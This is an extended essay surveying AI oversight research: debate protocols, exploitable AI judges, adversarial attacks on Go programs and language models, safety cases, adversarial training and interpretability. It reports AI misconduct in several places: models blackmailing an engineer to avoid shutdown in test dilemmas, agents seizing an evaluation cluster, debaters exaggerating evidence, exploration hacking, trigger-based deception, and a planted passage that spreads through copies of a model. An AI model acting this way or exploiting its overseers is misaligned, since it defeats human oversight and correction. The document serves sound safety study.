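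If Alice can't find a more stable argument, she may gain by exaggerating. If she says that 66 papers support the assumption, she passes the test even though six of her answers are false, and Bob has only a 9% chance of picking one of them. Her conclusion is true, so the guarantee against false conclusions doesn't apply, and training could reward her for overstating the evidence for true conclusions. The rules discourage this only if the limit is loose enough for her honest argument to pass.

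There is a reasonable case for demanding stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. They expect small values of ρ where a conclusion rests on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and law. If one witness's mistake could overturn a verdict, a court would probably want more evidence.

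This works better for summarizing a body of evidence than for checking a single piece of work. A literature review can lose a few studies without changing its conclusion, but a proof, a program or an empirical analysis may depend on every step. An AI that does research would produce many arguments of this kind, and an attacker trying to sabotage the research would look for the single step that the rest depends on.

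### What might get past the limit

The lower bound doesn't rule out better rules that use something its model omits. Li and colleagues suggest making more use of Bob's abilities, perhaps by letting him exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, but they don't say how. Their protocol requires him only to understand the structure of the argument, although he may be able to solve the same problems as Alice.

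Li and colleagues also consider giving the judge more than yes-or-no answers from the oracle. Under IP = PSPACE, a classic result in complexity theory, a single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, with no opponent. The method depends on knowing exactly how the computation works. Applying it to human judgement would require something like reading the code that runs in a person's head, which they consider implausible. They leave open whether weaker access would help.

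*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies two such kinds of extra structure, also with one prover and no opponent. In a robust computation, wrong answers to a small fraction ε of the oracle's questions never change the result. Robustness stays within Li and colleagues' limit because it implies that ρ is at most about 1/ε. If 5% of the answers can be wrong without changing the result, ρ is at most about 20.

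Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered human errors, but not against errors concentrated on one step of an argument with 99 necessary steps. However many people answer each question, a bare majority of wrong answers about one step, or about one in 198 of all the answers, is enough to overturn the conclusion. Chen and colleagues credit Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) with a proof of a similar limit for single-prover methods, which is that the checker has to verify every answer from an unpredictable oracle if the result depends on all of them.

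Their other method avoids this limit. It applies to an oracle whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a kind of formula in which changing one answer means changing nearly all the others. This makes lies easy to detect, so the checker needs to ask the oracle only one question, though the proof covers only cheaters with limited computing power. Although Chen and colleagues note that a standard technique can convert any database into this form, human judgements don't come with such a formula.

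## The case that AI overseers will be exploited

The theorems about debate treat the judge's answers as correct, whatever they are. They can also require many answers. In the example of Li and colleagues' rules, the judge gives 293 verdicts per question. People can't supply that many for every training question, so the judge will often be an AI model, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023), FAR.AI argued that the models under supervision will probably learn to exploit such judges.

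The argument has three steps.

1. Most plans for making an advanced AI system safe use other AI models to train it or check it. FAR.AI calls the advanced system the main system and the other models helpers. A debate judge is a helper. So is a reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings so that it can supply them faster and more cheaply.
2. An attacker with moderate resources can probably exploit any current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task. FAR.AI knew of none that had withstood a well-resourced attack.
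3. Training pushes the main system towards whatever the helper approves. If the helper approves some bad outputs and a search can find them, training will tend to find them too.

Ordinary training may be enough to teach a main system to exploit the helper that oversees it, because many methods for finding adversarial inputs are far simpler than the networks they defeat. FAR.AI's main fear is that a helper with good aims will still be exploitable, and will therefore train a main system with bad aims.

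In 2023, much of the evidence for the second step came from image classifiers. Researchers had known for almost ten years that tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. The best undefended classifier labelled 91% of unaltered pictures correctly. One of the best defenses guaranteed a correct label for 77.8% of pictures when the changes were very small, and for 54.6% when they were three times as large but still invisible to people.

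### Ability and incentive

FAR.AI compares methods by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. Ability depends on the computing power available to search for exploits and on how much information the main system has about the helper. That information may be limited to a rough description of the tests, or the main system may be able to try inputs on the helper or even read the helper's weights. The incentive is strongest when the helper's output is the training signal. It can also arise when the main system is situationally aware and has the goal of passing inspection.

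FAR.AI's ratings, which it describes as subjective, are as follows.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar forms of scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Audits with testing or transparency tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

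FAR.AI rates debate as high risk because the judge's verdict determines Alice's reward. It gives the same ratings to training on a reward model, even though that method has no Bob to point out mistakes. FAR.AI's reason is that scalable oversight helps a person who might be tricked, but can't help when the same output fools both the person and the AI assisting them. This conclusion seems hasty for debate, where Bob is rewarded for noticing what the judge missed, but only experiments can show how much he helps.

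Amplification by imitation gives the model much less to gain from making other copies fail. Suppose a copy of X is checking the job-training paper and asks other copies questions. If it words a question in a way that makes them fail, it gets a useless reply and its own answer gets worse, so it has reason to avoid such questions.

The ability rating is high because the copies are identical. A question that confuses one will probably confuse the rest, and X may have better information about its own weak points than any outsider. FAR.AI adds that this information might also protect X, since recognizing a harmful question could be easier than inventing one. The medium rating covers only the version in which X imitates the group, not the one that uses the group's judgments as a reward.

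One bad answer can still do a lot of damage. Suppose an appendix to the paper contains a passage that makes any copy of X vouch for the comparison group and repeat the passage in its reply. The copy that reads the appendix sends the passage to the copy that asked, which is then affected too and may quote it in its next nine questions. Soon most of the tree relies on the contractor's wording, and distillation then trains the next X on the copies' combined answer. FAR.AI describes this as an infection of the question tree, which security amplification is meant to prevent.

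### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

FAR.AI's most striking evidence came from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed any easy way to beat it, and an opponent can only place stones or pass.

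Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to win against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It began with random play and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into ending the game while behind on points. Trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that blocked the trick and trained a second adversary, which learned to trick KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. This adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games when KataGo played at a superhuman level.

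This adversary loses to human amateurs at Go. It beats KataGo only by exploiting something that KataGo misjudges. Human experts have since learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

Go programs of this kind also offer a rough test of amplification, because their training has a similar structure. A search consults the network about many continuations and picks a better move than the network would pick alone, and the network then learns to imitate the search. Search did stop the first adversary, and 32 positions were enough, according to FAR.AI's essay. But the second adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. A longer search consults the same network more often, so it may not correct a mistake that the network makes consistently.

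### Three attempts to harden Go programs

Unlike a frozen program, an overseer can be retrained when developers notice that something has fooled it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested whether retraining and other defenses would protect a Go program.

For the first defense, KataGo's developer had been adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training since December 2022. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a professional-level Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

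The first two defenses worked well against the attacks used to train them. The developer's version never lost to the original adversary, and the program from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games against earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the finished programs.

| Defense | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of the defended program's |
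|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attack positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games had found a new trick that made KataGo repeatedly give away two stones for nothing. The developer added examples of that too, but another adversary then won 56% of games against the updated program, even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks.

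Nine rounds of hardening made the program more difficult to beat than the original when it looked far ahead, and an adversary had to train for longer to beat it. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, whereas the programs seem to have learned to counter each one without learning a general defense.

This is more worrying for oversight than the original attack, because a judge that developers correct after every exploit is in much the same position as KataGo after nine rounds of retraining. But Go programs may be a special case. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program trains only against itself. Language models learn from far more varied material.

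### Whether capability brings robustness

FAR.AI found it plausible that AI systems are easy to exploit only because they aren't yet very good. Even KataGo was known to struggle with positions that call for careful counting, and FAR.AI thought a truly intelligent system might have far fewer such weaknesses.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of this idea in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They attacked language models ranging from under ten million to about 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as spotting spam and choosing the more helpful of two replies. These tasks are similar to a judge's, because the model reads a text and gives a verdict. Without safety training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, an attack that nearly always fooled the smallest model in one family fooled the largest less than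 20% of the time. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against one model than against another more than 50 times smaller.

Adversarial training helped models of every size, and on several tasks five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But at any given size the attacker had the advantage, because if the defender doubled the compute used for this training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think that defense could eventually require less compute than attack. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the sizes they tested.

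Later evidence from much larger models also suggests that capability alone does little to make a model resistant to attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the differences in their resistance to attacks in a public competition (R² = 0.097). The developer's effort on defenses seemed to matter far more. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models (correlation of −0.64), but with only seven models this could easily be chance.

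Newer models aren't always safer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with automated attacks meant to extract harmful answers. The two kinds of attack used on all three models succeeded 5.8% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5, and 8.2% against Fable 5.1, the newest.

### More time to think

Extra reasoning has given more encouraging results. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two of OpenAI's reasoning models think for longer without training them against any attack. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite a planted message meant to change its answer. In another, it had to look up a fact on a web page that contained hostile instructions. As the models thought for longer, the attacks usually succeeded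 less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

More thinking helped only when the right response was clear. When it was debatable whether an answer would break the rules, attackers could often find a wording that made the request look acceptable. Whether the evidence supports the conclusion is also debatable, though a debate might help by narrowing the dispute to a single table.

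The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the model and on what the attacker can see. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it helps most in models that are already robust. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning makes a model easier to attack if attackers can read the reasoning. A judge that shows its full reasoning to the debaters might therefore become easier to exploit the longer it reasons.

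Reasoning models do seem to resist attacks better overall. In the tests collected in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest average attack success rates, at about 17%. The survey attributes the low rates partly to the models' reasoning about whether to refuse and partly to large-scale testing by their developers.

### Whether exploits become too expensive to find

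An overseer with weaknesses could still be safe in practice if finding them took too much effort. FAR.AI's essay compares this hope to the history of cryptography. For decades, people broke nearly every new cipher, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the United States adopted in 2001, has withstood every serious attempt so far.

The best-defended language models have become much harder to break. Their developers now combine several safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested two systems released six months apart for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second. But the institute has found a widely applicable jailbreak for every system it has tested.

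In July 2026, FAR.AI compared how much it would cost to attack different models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It combined known techniques into a large set of attacks and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one area. The cost was as low as $24 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It credits the difference to more than a year of work on layered defenses.

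Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has changed his mind as a result. He said in a 2026 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that he had spent much of his career arguing that attackers would keep the advantage. He now thinks defenders can win when the attacker wants detailed harmful help over a long conversation. Such an attack must get the model to understand the harmful purpose and comply for thousands of words without triggering any safeguard.

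Gleave contrasts this with the older problem of making a classifier change its answer. A debate judge is much more like the classifier, because Alice needs it to give only one wrong verdict, and the judge doesn't have to produce anything that would look suspicious to a monitor. The filters that guard language models also give simple verdicts, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the strongest known attack on such filters evades them almost completely.

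FAR.AI's test also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt based on the last response. Training a model against a judge is an adaptive search. In the tests of the three Anthropic models, most attacks that still worked were adaptive, while fixed disguises almost never succeeded. Fable 5 had also failed in ordinary use a few weeks before FAR.AI published its results. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted access to the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, which Anthropic then fixed.

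A price that deters a criminal may be trivial compared with the cost of a training run. Gleave estimates that training a research model with 120 billion parameters would cost about $2 million. A $14,000 search is 0.7% of that, and even a search ten times as expensive would be a smaller share than the adversary's 14% in Go. The comparison is loose, because fooling a judge is a different task from extracting dangerous help. But a model makes its attempts to fool the judge as part of training, so they add no extra cost.

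### Designing for exploitable helpers

FAR.AI preferred a different approach, which it calls fault-tolerant alignment. Its researchers doubted that anyone would make helpers robust soon, so they looked for ways to train a main system safely with helpers that are not robust.

One suggestion is to start from a model that imitates people and let training move it only a certain distance in search of higher reward. This reduces the pressure to find the helper's errors, but it also limits how far the model can improve on the people it imitates.

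Another is to rewind the main system when the judge turns out to have rewarded padded papers. The developer corrects the judge, returns the system to a version from before the padding began, and retrains it. The judge then only has to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly. If the retrained system behaves very differently from the old one, that is a sign the old one was exploiting something. The method depends on somebody noticing the padding, and the results in Go suggest that the retrained system may find a variation of the trick.

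Developers can also use several different kinds of helper and treat an alarm from any of them as a warning. They can keep the main system from practising on helpers that give no training signal, such as tools for inspecting a model's internals. They can't protect a debate judge this way, because the debaters learn from its verdicts.

### The odds in 2023 and the position now

In its 2023 essay, FAR.AI gave rough odds on whether adversarial robustness would be solved before or after the arrival of transformative AI, meaning systems so capable that much of the world economy would come to depend on them. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, a fairly low bar that allowed for smaller losses.

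- It put the chance of a solution before transformative AI at 20%, through either a sudden insight or steady progress.
- It put the chance of a solution afterwards at 45%, because there would be far more money at stake and AI could do much of the research.
- It put the chance that nobody ever solves the problem at 35%, since better AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

On these figures there was an 80% chance that overseers would still be exploitable when developers used them to train the first transformative systems.

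These odds were personal judgements, made before reasoning models and most of today's layered safeguards existed. The best-defended models now resist outsiders seeking dangerous help better than the essay led one to expect. By Gleave's account, a determined expert needs weeks to find a widely applicable jailbreak in them. There is much less reason to revise the odds for overseers, because the safeguards behind this improvement screen for harmful content, and a padded paper or a misleading argument about wages contains none. There may also be less time left for the early solution, since the UK AI Security Institute found that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI can complete was doubling about every eight months.

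## The case for tolerating rare errors in oversight and guarding against disasters separately

If FAR.AI's odds are about right, developers will train the first transformative systems with overseers that have exploitable weaknesses. This need not end in disaster if each mistake does little harm and developers can correct it in time. In 2021 Christiano proposed dividing the problem of making AI safe according to the stakes. Oversight only has to be right on average in low-stakes settings, but developers need other methods as well where a single decision could cause a catastrophe.

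### When no single decision matters much

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The definition also requires that the AI systems in use cannot corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people.

Developers in such a setting can train on the decisions that come up, so they don't have to guess in advance which situations will cause trouble.

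Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let L be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system of similar ability, to the order of

L × k × √T

Suppose one decision can lose at most 1 point and the delay is ten decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the limit is 1,000 points after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is 10,000 points, or 0.01 per decision. But if one decision could lose a million points, the limit would be too high to be useful.

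Limits of this form are standard for convex problems, in which gradual improvement can't get stuck at a poor solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so Christiano has no proof that the limit holds. He still expects a similar limit because, if training fails to find the best solution, that should hold back a badly behaved model as much as a well-behaved one.

An AI system can still do harm when the stakes of each decision are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people couldn't understand what the AI was doing, their situation could still gradually get worse.

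Even in a low-stakes setting, the overseer must avoid consistent errors that a model can find during training. A judge may be right about 99% of ordinary papers, but the relevant average is its accuracy on the papers a model writes once it has learned to pad them.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for the research agent in the sealed datacentre, setting out what a developer would have to show before relying on the agent. The agent learns through debate to give correct answers.

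**Good human input.** Every debate is judged by a person or by a model that predicts the person's judgement. Random errors should average out over training, so Buhl and colleagues are concerned only with systematic ones. They need limits on how far people's judgements depart from the truth and how far the model's predictions depart from people's judgements. Trial debates on mathematics questions with known answers could help to establish the first limit, although the results might not carry over to questions that nobody can check. The second is harder to defend if the model might deliberately misreport human judgements, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest premises to secure. They suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people tend to get wrong.

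Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so to argue that debate rewards truth, the developer compares them with those of an imaginary procedure, M. M would write out every possible argument and counterargument and ask a judge about every path through them. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, which requires rules that defeat obfuscated arguments, and that M's answers are mostly true and stay true when small errors occur.

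M could be wrong even with a perfect judge. In the debate about the job-training paper, Alice might use "trainee" in one subclaim to mean anyone who enrolled and in another to mean anyone who finished the course. Each subclaim would be true, but the conclusion drawn from them could be false, and a judge who sees only the last claim on each path would not notice. Cross-examination can expose this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Some true answers, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail, might also lose because nobody can defend them step by step.

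Good debate rules help only if training brings both debaters close to their best strategies. Buhl and colleagues see exploration hacking as the main danger, so they require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards from strategies it hasn't tried.

Nobody yet knows how to show that a debater isn't holding back during training. One idea is to freeze Alice and go on training Bob. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing well. But Alice and Bob may be the same model in two roles, and Bob could be holding back too. Another idea is to take many answers from a trusted model, keep the best, and use its score to estimate how much reward a model with more training ought to find. Researchers could also build models that hack exploration and see which countermeasures work. Buhl and colleagues think this problem is more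 manageable than detecting scheming, because developers can measure reward, whereas scheming is hard even to define.

**Continued training in use.** A model might perform well in training and change its behaviour once people rely on it. In the sketch, debates therefore continue during use, covering every answer and action, and the developer regularly retrains the model with the same reward as before. A version of the model also learns, again through debate, to answer questions about the agent's final paper, such as whether it contains untrue claims. The developer then runs several debates about the paper and uses it only if it passes all of them. As with voting, the repetition helps against random errors but not against a passage that misleads the judge every time.

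### How many mistakes a disaster takes

If these premises hold, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, ε. The safety case still has to show that this share is tolerable. Buhl and colleagues treat the agent as if it had chosen its mistakes to do as much harm as possible. They argue that the agent would need to take some number of bad actions, Z, to sabotage a piece of research without being caught, and that it is unlikely to take that many before the developer resets the datacentre.

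Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, an average of 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in ten million. But an agent deliberately sabotaging research could take ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others, and still average 0.1%. The argument therefore requires a limit on bad actions in each run, which a low average doesn't provide.

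Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their calculation. It requires that separate runs can't cooperate, but copies of the same model might reason alike enough to coordinate without communicating.

The datacentre also has to contain the agent. The sketch lists three ways the agent could do harm: producing false papers, hiding malicious code in what it sends out, and escaping. It works through only the first, but the others are no longer hypothetical. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, discusses an incident in which AI agents being tested by OpenAI took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. He now thinks that a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. If he is right, the stakes in many settings are higher than they look.

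Even in a suitable setting, the safety case supports only a limit on the share of wrong answers. It excludes questions that depend on value judgements and assumes a system that is not extremely superhuman. It also doesn't reliably catch a paper that misleads readers with only true statements, or a series of such papers that slowly steers a research programme in the wrong direction. Buhl and colleagues themselves conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

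### When one mistake is enough

In a high-stakes setting, the safety case can't rely on tolerating occasional bad actions, because even one may be unacceptable, or on retraining the model afterwards, because that comes too late. The developer then needs some other reason to believe that the model will behave in use as it did in training.

A clean record in training is weaker evidence than it might seem. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considers a model that behaves acceptably in all of its n training decisions and then makes m decisions in use. An observer who starts out with no idea of the failure rate, and treats every rate as equally likely, should put the chance of at least one failure in use at

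m / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean decisions in training, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 decisions and about 50% over the next million. These figures assume the model can't tell training from use. If it can, and has a reason to behave differently, a clean record could be almost no evidence that it will be reliable in use.

Buhl and colleagues suggest ways to extend their argument to these settings. The agent could propose many actions, and debates could test them before the agent carries any out. Researchers could also look for "bad contexts", circumstances in which the model would answer differently, and the same methods might help provide exploration guarantees. A more speculative hope is that people make fewer errors about the most harmful actions, so that the errors they miss are mostly trivial. This seems plausible for mistakes that arise by chance,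 but an adversary would search for the harmful actions that people misjudge.

The low-stakes argument could still be useful before anyone solves the high-stakes problem. Early systems with human-level abilities might do alignment research under careful restrictions, and their results could help make later systems safe.

### Searching for failures in advance

In 2018 Christiano described three sets of techniques for preventing catastrophic failures: adversarial training, interpretability (which he called transparency) and verification. He thought it might be impossible to make systems like today's safe, and that the difficulty of preventing these failures was one of the most likely reasons, but he saw no decisive obstacle to any of the three.

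Christiano's hopes depend on a distinction between benign and malign failures. A model that misreads an unusual regression table and draws the wrong conclusion has failed benignly. A model fails malignly when it uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, such as disabling the system that monitors it. Christiano wants to rule out only malign failures, and he hopes to train a model that never gives an output its overseer would recognise as catastrophic. The overseer would have to be considerably smarter than the model. Amplification is meant to provide such an overseer, since a large group of copies could spend days examining an output that one copy produced in seconds.

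In Christiano's version of adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, searches for failures, and the amplified overseer decides which of them are catastrophes.

The adversary may miss some failures no matter how long it searches. Christiano describes a model whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would reveal about 24 failures, and a search a million times as long would reveal only about 20 more. The world contains far more situations than any test, so the model will eventually face some that the adversary never reached. Christiano suggests making the adversary's job easier, which the other two techniques can help with.

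Shah objected that adversarial training has to find every way the model could fail, because a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. An adversary with enough information about the model might find them all, but Shah thought it would be very hard to know that it had. If a search finds nothing, the model could be safe or the adversary could be too weak.

### An experiment with violent stories

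Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A second model, the classifier, blocked any new sentence in which a character was injured, with injuries standing in for catastrophes. Ziegler said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), that the team had hoped for a system that would never produce an injury, whatever the input.

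The classifier began with about 166,000 labelled examples and then went through three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first, hired writers wrote passages that the classifier accepted even though they described an injury. In the second, another language model paraphrased these passages. In the third, the writers used a tool that showed which words most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

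Ziegler and colleagues measured how long the writers took to find each new failure, which is close to the measure of security that Christiano had proposed for overseers. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes before the three rounds of attack and retraining to 26 minutes after them. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the 44 could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 67. The three rounds therefore roughly doubled the time an attacker needed, which is a small gain against an adversary that can make millions of attempts.

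Adversarial training brought no visible improvement on ordinary stories. The classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries both before and after it. Very high reliability is hard to measure by random sampling because misses are so rare, and telling two good classifiers apart would take far more than the 100,000 passages in the test.

The Redwood team later said that its first public account had been too positive. One researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of describing an injury, low enough to let it through. One explanation the team offered was that the writers were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly produced borderline cases and the classifier never trained on the most blatant failures. It may also have learned to recognise the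 style of passages written with the tool instead of more about injuries.

The experiment has limited bearing on Christiano's proposal because these failures were benign. The classifier was small and often didn't understand what it read, and a larger model would have caught many of the injuries it missed. The team concluded that later tests should use disasters that only a competent model could cause, because refraining from a difficult harmful act should be easier for a model than understanding every sentence it reads.

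### Training on the test, and models that suspect one

A more recent study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), looked at harmful acts that do require competence. It used Anthropic's Claude models, some of which had behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

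Training on about 10,000 dilemmas like those in the test, in which the model resisted temptation, lowered its misbehaviour rate on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not improve the results of separate automated audits for misbehaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

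A different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, reduced misbehaviour on the test by as much as the larger set of test-like cases, though it was one twenty-eighth the size. It also led to better results in the audits. So training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the examples it uses. But the result is a reason for caution about adversarial training, because the most natural response to a failure is to train on more cases like it. Christiano now says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

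Models may also recognise a test. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with models whose original training ended before anyone published the dilemmas, so those models couldn't have read about them, but later models might have. Good behaviour in a constructed test is weaker evidence when the model can tell it is being tested, because a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would get the same results as one that always behaved well.

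Developers can also watch a model in use and try to stop it before it does harm, but this is becoming more difficult. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that monitors depend on are weakening. According to the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than it had expected.

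Tests that a model can recognise are a bigger problem in high-stakes settings than in low-stakes ones. The continued training in the debate safety case uses the agent's real work, so developers don't have to construct a convincing imitation. But to prevent a catastrophe that must not happen even once, they have to put the model in a situation that hasn't arisen yet, which it may recognise as artificial.

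### Descriptions of bad inputs

Some situations are impossible to construct. Hubinger uses Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Nobody knew the primes when Hubinger wrote, but somebody might publish them one day. A deceptive model could behave perfectly until it saw them, then turn against its users. An adversary would have to factor the number to create the input that triggers this behaviour, while the model only has to multiply two numbers to recognise it. A model could also wait until a certain date to turn against its users.

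Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe a bad input without producing it, an approach Hubinger develops as relaxed adversarial training. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. The overseer then has to work out how the model would behave on an input that fits the description.

In Hubinger's version, the overseer estimates two probabilities for each description α, and multiplies them:

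P(α comes true in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given α)

The adversary looks for the description of a situation with the largest product of two probabilities: that the situation will arise, and that the model would behave unacceptably in it. Training penalises the model by that product. If a situation has a one in 1,000 chance of arising and the model would behave unacceptably in it half the time, the penalty is one in 2,000. An honest mistake doesn't count as unacceptable. Weighting by probability also means that a useless description such as "a situation in which the model wants to kill everyone", which any model would otherwise fail, carries almost no penalty if the overseer has good grounds to think that no such situation will arise.

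An amplified version of the model acts as both adversary and overseer. A person working with many copies of the model should have all the information that one copy has, including which conditions would change its behaviour. But if the model is already deceptive, its copies may be too. Hubinger suggests that the overseer instead be an earlier version that developers still trust. If it finds a problem, it can search back through the saved versions to find where the problem began, and training can restart from just before that point.

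The overseer can't run the model on an input that doesn't exist, so it has to predict the model's behaviour from how the model works inside. The scheme therefore depends on interpretability. Hubinger wants the overseer to be uncertain by default, so that a model it can't understand receives a large penalty. The penalty can guide training towards a safe model only if some useful model is transparent enough to convince the overseer that it is safe, and this is the hardest condition to meet.

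One reader objected that such a penalty might teach the model only to look acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern, but answered that the penalty has to work only until the model becomes deceptive. He hoped to use it early to enforce some simple property that rules deception out.

### Looking inside the model

Christiano's case for interpretability is that training improves only those parts of a network that affect its behaviour on the training data. A part that does nothing during training can't become intelligent, and a malign failure requires intelligence. The machinery behind such a failure must therefore already be active during training, where researchers can study it without finding the input that would trigger the failure.

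He illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. The humans solve every problem they are given in tests, so the aliens might conclude that they always will. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape.

Understanding a model's thoughts probably requires an overseer smarter than the model. Christiano hoped that amplification would provide one at every stage, with a group of model copies always a little smarter than the single model it inspects. Methods that let people understand today's models could then remain useful as models improve.

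He also warned against relying on these methods to correct a model repeatedly. If developers retrain whenever their tools reveal a plan to misbehave, they may remove only the plans that the tools can detect. A developer with any doubts about the tools should treat one such discovery as a near miss and rethink the whole project.

Shah thought that interpretability would make systems safer but would not guarantee safety, because nobody can be sure that the tools reveal every possible failure in a form that people understand. Shah also doubted one of Hubinger's examples, in which researchers divide a model into its picture of the world, its search for good actions and its objective, because intelligent systems might work in many ways that don't divide up like this. Shah later withdrew the comment as too unclear to publish, but the doubt seems reasonable, since an overseer can't inspect a separate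 objective if the model doesn't have one.

### Proving that no bad input exists

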